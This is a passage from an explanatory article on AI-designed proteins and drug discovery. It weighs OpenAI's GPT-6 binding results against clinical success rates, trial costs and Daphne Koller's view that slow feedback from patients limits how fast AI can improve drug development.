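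OpenAI also reported scores from tests done entirely on computers. GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how small molecules sit in a protein 93% of the time, compared with 50% for a specialised program. The structures in such tests were public, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have memorised some of them. OpenAI's best internal model was far worse than a specialised program at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, scoring 0.38 against 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

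### What the binding test left open

The published results don't include how tightly the proteins bind, which strongly affects whether a drug can work. At a blood concentration of 10 nanomoles per litre, a molecule that occupies half of its target at 1 nanomole per litre would occupy about 91% of it. One that needs 1,000 nanomoles per litre to occupy half would occupy about 1%. A sensitive assay could count both as binders.

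A few of the 35 binders may also be false positives. If the assay wrongly signalled binding for 1% of designs that don't bind, it would produce about three false positives among the 322 designs. The single TrkA binder would be the most doubtful, since 64 non-binding designs would produce at least one false positive 47% of the time. False positives could hardly account for all 18 IL-17A binders.

Even a tight binder may attach to a part of the target that doesn't matter. A protein meant to block VEGF-A, for example, has to stop VEGF-A from reaching its receptor. Google DeepMind (2024) tested its specialised program AlphaProteo on eight targets and found strong binders for seven, including all five targets in OpenAI's experiment. AlphaProteo's VEGF-A binders also blocked the protein's signal in human cells. OpenAI plans similar tests of whether its proteins do anything useful once attached.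 The Japanese news site oaoage, in *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists specificity, stability, biological activity and safety as questions for later stages.

An earlier OpenAI project did test activity in living cells. *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* (August 2025) describes how a smaller model trained on protein data redesigned proteins that can turn ordinary cells back into stem cells. In cultured cells, the redesigned proteins raised markers of that change about 50-fold compared with the natural ones. OpenAI noted that computer scores for protein models often have limited value, because a better score may not mean a more useful protein.

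This was a stronger test than binding because the proteins had to work inside a cell, but it didn't involve a disease or patients. The natural proteins convert very few cells, so a 50-fold rise starts from a low base, and higher marker levels don't guarantee healthy stem cells. Stem cells can also form tumours, and assessing that risk would take long studies in animals and people.

### A ligand is not yet a drug

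A ligand is a molecule that binds to a target. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, a 2026 perspective by Andreas Bender, Jack Scannell, David Shaywitz and colleagues, distinguishes the search for ligands from the search for drugs, because a ligand search considers only some of the properties a drug needs. The failures described in earlier sections show why the other properties matter.

| What a drug needs besides binding | What happened without it | Where tests usually begin |
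|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, so that it does little except its intended job | Torcetrapib raised aldosterone as well as blocking CETP | Assays on other proteins |
| Enough exposure in the right tissue | Problems with absorption and metabolism caused about 40% of clinical failures in 1991 | Animals and cultured human cells |
| Tolerable toxicity | Fialuridine caused fatal liver damage after about three months | Animals |
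| A target that drives the disease | Dalcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol without preventing heart attacks | Human genetics |
| Benefit to patients | NXY-059 protected animals' brains but did not reduce disability in people | Phase II |

Exposure would be a particular problem for some of the GPT-6 designs. Stomach enzymes break down proteins, so patients would normally have to inject a minibinder. The kidneys quickly remove proteins that small unless chemists attach them to something larger. For MDM2, 85% of the redesigned proteins bound, but MDM2 works inside cells, which injected proteins usually can't enter.

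The five minibinder targets are better supported. Doctors already use antibodies against IL-17A, VEGF-A and PD-L1, so researchers know that blocking those proteins helps some patients. But that knowledge came from human trials of other drugs and doesn't depend on whether any of the GPT-6 designs bound. TrkA is less reassuring because BenevolentAI's unsuccessful eczema drug blocked the family of proteins that includes it.

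*AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) compares the more than one million known bioactive ligands in public databases with the few thousand drugs on the market. The ratio suggests that fewer than one ligand in a hundred becomes a drug, but it isn't a failure rate, because nobody tried to develop most of them. A better estimate of the failure rate has to start from real drug programmes.

### From 40% to under 3%

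Hingorani and colleagues put the chance that a programme passes preclinical research at 40%, and in Chancellor's data a programme that enters human trials has a 6.7% chance of approval. Together:

0.40 × 0.067 = 0.027, or 2.7%

The 40% estimate of preclinical success is the weaker number. The other estimates, 35% and 66%, would give overall success rates of 2.3% and 4.4%. Keeping the 40% but using Wong and colleagues' higher clinical success rate of 13.8% would give 5.5%. However, most of these figures start at a later stage than a newly discovered binder, since chemists usually spend a long time improving such a molecule before they test its safety in animals. For a molecule known only to bind, under 3% is a reasonable estimate and may be too high.

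Evidence about the target can raise the estimate considerably. Minikel and colleagues found that programmes with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed in clinical trials as those without it. If the average success rate is 6.7%, programmes with genetic support should succeed about 16% of the time, or 6% of the time counting from the start of preclinical research.

A target that another drug has already shown to work in patients should help by a similar amount. Lack of efficacy accounts for about 52% of the late failures in Harrison's breakdown. If a proven target eliminated all of these efficacy failures, the success rate would rise from 28% to 45% in Phase II and from 55% to 72% in Phase III. The chance of approval from the start of preclinical research would double to about 6%. The actual gain would be smaller, because a weak molecule can fail against a good target, and the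 new drug would have to compete with the old one.

| What is known about the programme | Estimated chance of approval |
|---|---|
| It is entering preclinical research | 2.7% |
| It is entering preclinical research and has a molecule that binds | 2.7% |
| Its target has genetic support | About 6% |
| Another drug has shown that its target works | Up to about 6% |
| Its drug has passed Phase I | 14% |
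| Its drug has passed Phase II | 50% |

The gain from genetic support should not be multiplied by the gain from a proven target, because both are evidence that the target drives the disease. Once a drug against that target has worked in patients, the genetics adds little.

The second row is the same as the first because nearly every programme that enters preclinical research has a molecule that binds. By the odds rule, a result doesn't change the odds if sound and flawed programmes get it equally often. The 2.7% already includes the binding result, so raising it for a good assay would count the same evidence twice.

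Binding does matter to someone who starts from an untested design. Only 10.9% of the GPT-6 designs bound, and a design that doesn't bind has practically no chance of becoming a drug. A positive result therefore makes a design about nine times as likely to become one, for example by raising its chance from 0.3% to 2.7%. An unusual binding result could matter more. If a model produced a selective binder for a target that chemists had failed to hit for decades, researchers could test whether blocking that target helps patients, although they would be no more likely than before to be right about the target.

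Counting molecules instead of programmes can also make the prospects look better than they are. If each of the 35 binders had an independent 2.7% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval would be 61%. But 18 of them share one target and would probably succeed or fail largely together. If the 35 binders represent only five independent chances, the figure falls to 13%. The 13% also assumes that a company takes up all five, but OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept.

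### Where better predictions would matter most

Shaywitz recounts that the perspective modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rates at each stage of drug development, and that better clinical success, especially around Phase II, had the greatest effect. A simple calculation with Chancellor's rates also shows the largest gain in Phase II. Raising the success rate of a single phase by ten percentage points would increase the likelihood of approval from 6.7% to 8.1% for Phase I, 9.1% for Phase II and 7.9% for Phase III.

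Most AI work is on earlier stages, largely because researchers have more data there. The perspective calls AI's clinical effect so far "disappointingly limited". *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) contrasts that judgement with the more than $40 billion that venture capitalists have invested in AI biopharma this decade. The phrase describes the available evidence better than AI's capabilities, because the clinical record is still too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

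The perspective also separates testing a model from testing how well it works in a real project. Two models can have nearly the same overall score, yet one may be good at finding the few best molecules while the other is good at rejecting toxic ones. A company that has thousands of ligands but cannot tell which will harm the liver needs the second model, and a high score on a binding benchmark is little help in deciding which model to buy.

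### The optimists' case

One argument for optimism is that AI makes each attempt much faster and cheaper. Biohub, a non-profit research organisation, says a single preclinical binder typically takes three to four years to develop, and that its model ESMFold2 can produce designs ready for testing in days. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the three to four years include the work that follows the initial design. Santoro (2026), in an essay on the economics of AI drug discovery, gives a fuller comparison. Insilico Medicine reports going from choosing a target to having a drug candidate in about 18 months for $2.6 million, compared with a usual four to six years.

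If each programme has a 2.7% chance, companies need about 37 for each approved drug, so cheap attempts should help. But companies also have to pay for the trials. At Chancellor's rates, each approval requires taking about 15 drugs into Phase I, seven into Phase II and two into Phase III. Using Santoro's average costs of $4 million, $13 million and $20 million per trial:

15 × 4 + 7 × 13 + 2 × 20 = 191

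That is $191 million in trial costs per approval, and the true figure is much higher because many Phase III trials cost far more than $20 million. These trial costs would not change even if AI made designing a molecule free.

Cheap design should help most where the main thing missing is a molecule. Many rare diseases result from a defect in a single known gene, so researchers already have good evidence about the cause, but there may be too few patients to repay the cost of years of chemistry. Time's *If AI Can Model Cells Science Can Deliver Cures* (2026), an essay by a doctor who treated children with rare diseases, says that 95% of those diseases have no cure. For many of them, a cheap and reasonably good molecule could make a trial possible.

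Better molecules could also help researchers learn more from failure. Suppose a target has a 10% chance of being right, and a drug aimed at a wrong target always fails. If the drug is poor and would succeed only 30% of the time with the right target, a failed trial lowers the chance that the target is right from 10% to about 7%, so another company might reasonably try it again. If the drug is good enough to succeed 80% of the time with the right target, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%, and companies can move on to other targets.

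This benefit could be large in fields such as Alzheimer's disease, where companies have tried many drugs based on a few ideas. It doesn't require AI to have any knowledge of the disease, but it would take years to appear because testing bad ideas cleanly would first produce a series of clear failures.

The most ambitious hope is that AI will learn to choose drug targets. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, argues that the key is to predict how human cells respond to any disturbance that causes disease. Such a model might find a mechanism shared by several diseases, so that one drug could treat them all. The investor Robert Nelsen told Primack and Rychlewski that these models will "fundamentally disrupt the industry" once they have enough data on cells and populations, though he also wants regulatory reform and eventually quantum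 computing. These models would address the efficacy failures that better binders can't prevent.

### Koller and the slow feedback from patients

Daphne Koller spent much of her career in AI research before founding insitro, a company that uses machine learning to study disease. She expects AI to transform medicine eventually, but in the essay that Shaywitz discusses, she argues that scientists don't yet know enough biology for even a clever system to work out cures from existing knowledge. She divides the work into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on the mechanism, and matching the drug to patients. Most of AI's visible progress, including the GPT-6 proteins, has been in making drugs. She says companies are getting good at this, but that the drugs often act on the wrong mechanisms.

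Her explanation is that AI improves fastest when feedback is quick, cheap and accurate. A programmer can run code and see within seconds whether it works. A system that gets an answer every minute can make more than 500,000 attempts in a year. After that same year, a company waiting two years for a Phase II result still doesn't know whether its drug works. More computing power can't shorten a trial that has to wait for Alzheimer's disease to progress in its patients.

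Binding tests fall between these extremes, since laboratories can make and test hundreds of proteins quickly. By Koller's account, AI should therefore keep getting better at designing binders, and the 10.9% will probably soon be out of date. The same account gives no reason to expect Phase II success to improve nearly as fast.

Proof checkers provide far stronger grounds for accepting an AI system's output than assays do. A proof checker is a program that confirms that every step of a mathematical proof follows from the accepted rules. If it works correctly and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, any proof that passes is correct, even if the AI system submitted a million bad proofs first. A binding assay checks only one of the many things a drug needs, and its result is sometimes wrong. If it gave a false signal for 1% of designs, a million useless designs would produce 10,000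 apparent binders. Repeating the assay can remove most of those errors, but it can't show whether blocking the target helps a patient.

Optimists can reply that cells are much quicker to test than patients. If a model predicts how switching off a gene will change a cell, a laboratory can switch it off and check. Researchers could use such experiments to steadily correct a model of the kind Greka describes. Koller counters that existing datasets cover very little of what matters. They contain hundreds of millions of single cells, but only a few disturbances in a few settings, even before dose, time or disease are considered. The chemist Derek Lowe, whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, doubts that anyone knows how to clean up such data for machine learning.

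More experiments could fill the gaps in coverage, but researchers would still have to infer from cells what will happen in patients. How hard that is depends on the disease. A model that accurately predicts how cells from cystic fibrosis patients behave could predict a good deal about treatment, since those cells have the defect that causes the disease. For Alzheimer's disease, nobody has shown that any cell culture reproduces what goes wrong over decades in a human brain, so a model could predict every experiment in such a culture perfectly and still lead researchers to the wrong target.

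Koller has a commercial interest in this argument, because insitro's business depends on collecting the kind of human data she says is missing. But the pattern of drug development supports her. About a quarter of the drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it. The number of new targets entering the pipeline each year has also fallen sharply over a decade, while the pipeline nearly doubled. If a shortage of molecules were the main obstacle, companies with better design tools should be spreading out to new targets.

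She thinks researchers need models of particular diseases that are good enough to guide treatment, not a complete model of human biology. Shaywitz adds that a prediction can be useful even when nobody can explain why it works, as long as it has proved reliable in people. Human genetics already meets that standard to some extent.

If a blood test after three months reliably predicted whether patients would be better off after three years, companies could stop bad drugs sooner and AI systems would have something to learn from. But early measures can mislead badly, as they did with torcetrapib. Shaywitz, who worked on such measures at Merck, recalls that a team needed a lot of evidence before it would end a programme because of one. Collecting that evidence means following many patients, across several drugs that work in different ways, until the real outcome is known. A company that paid for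 the work would also be helping its competitors, so Shaywitz suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies share the cost.
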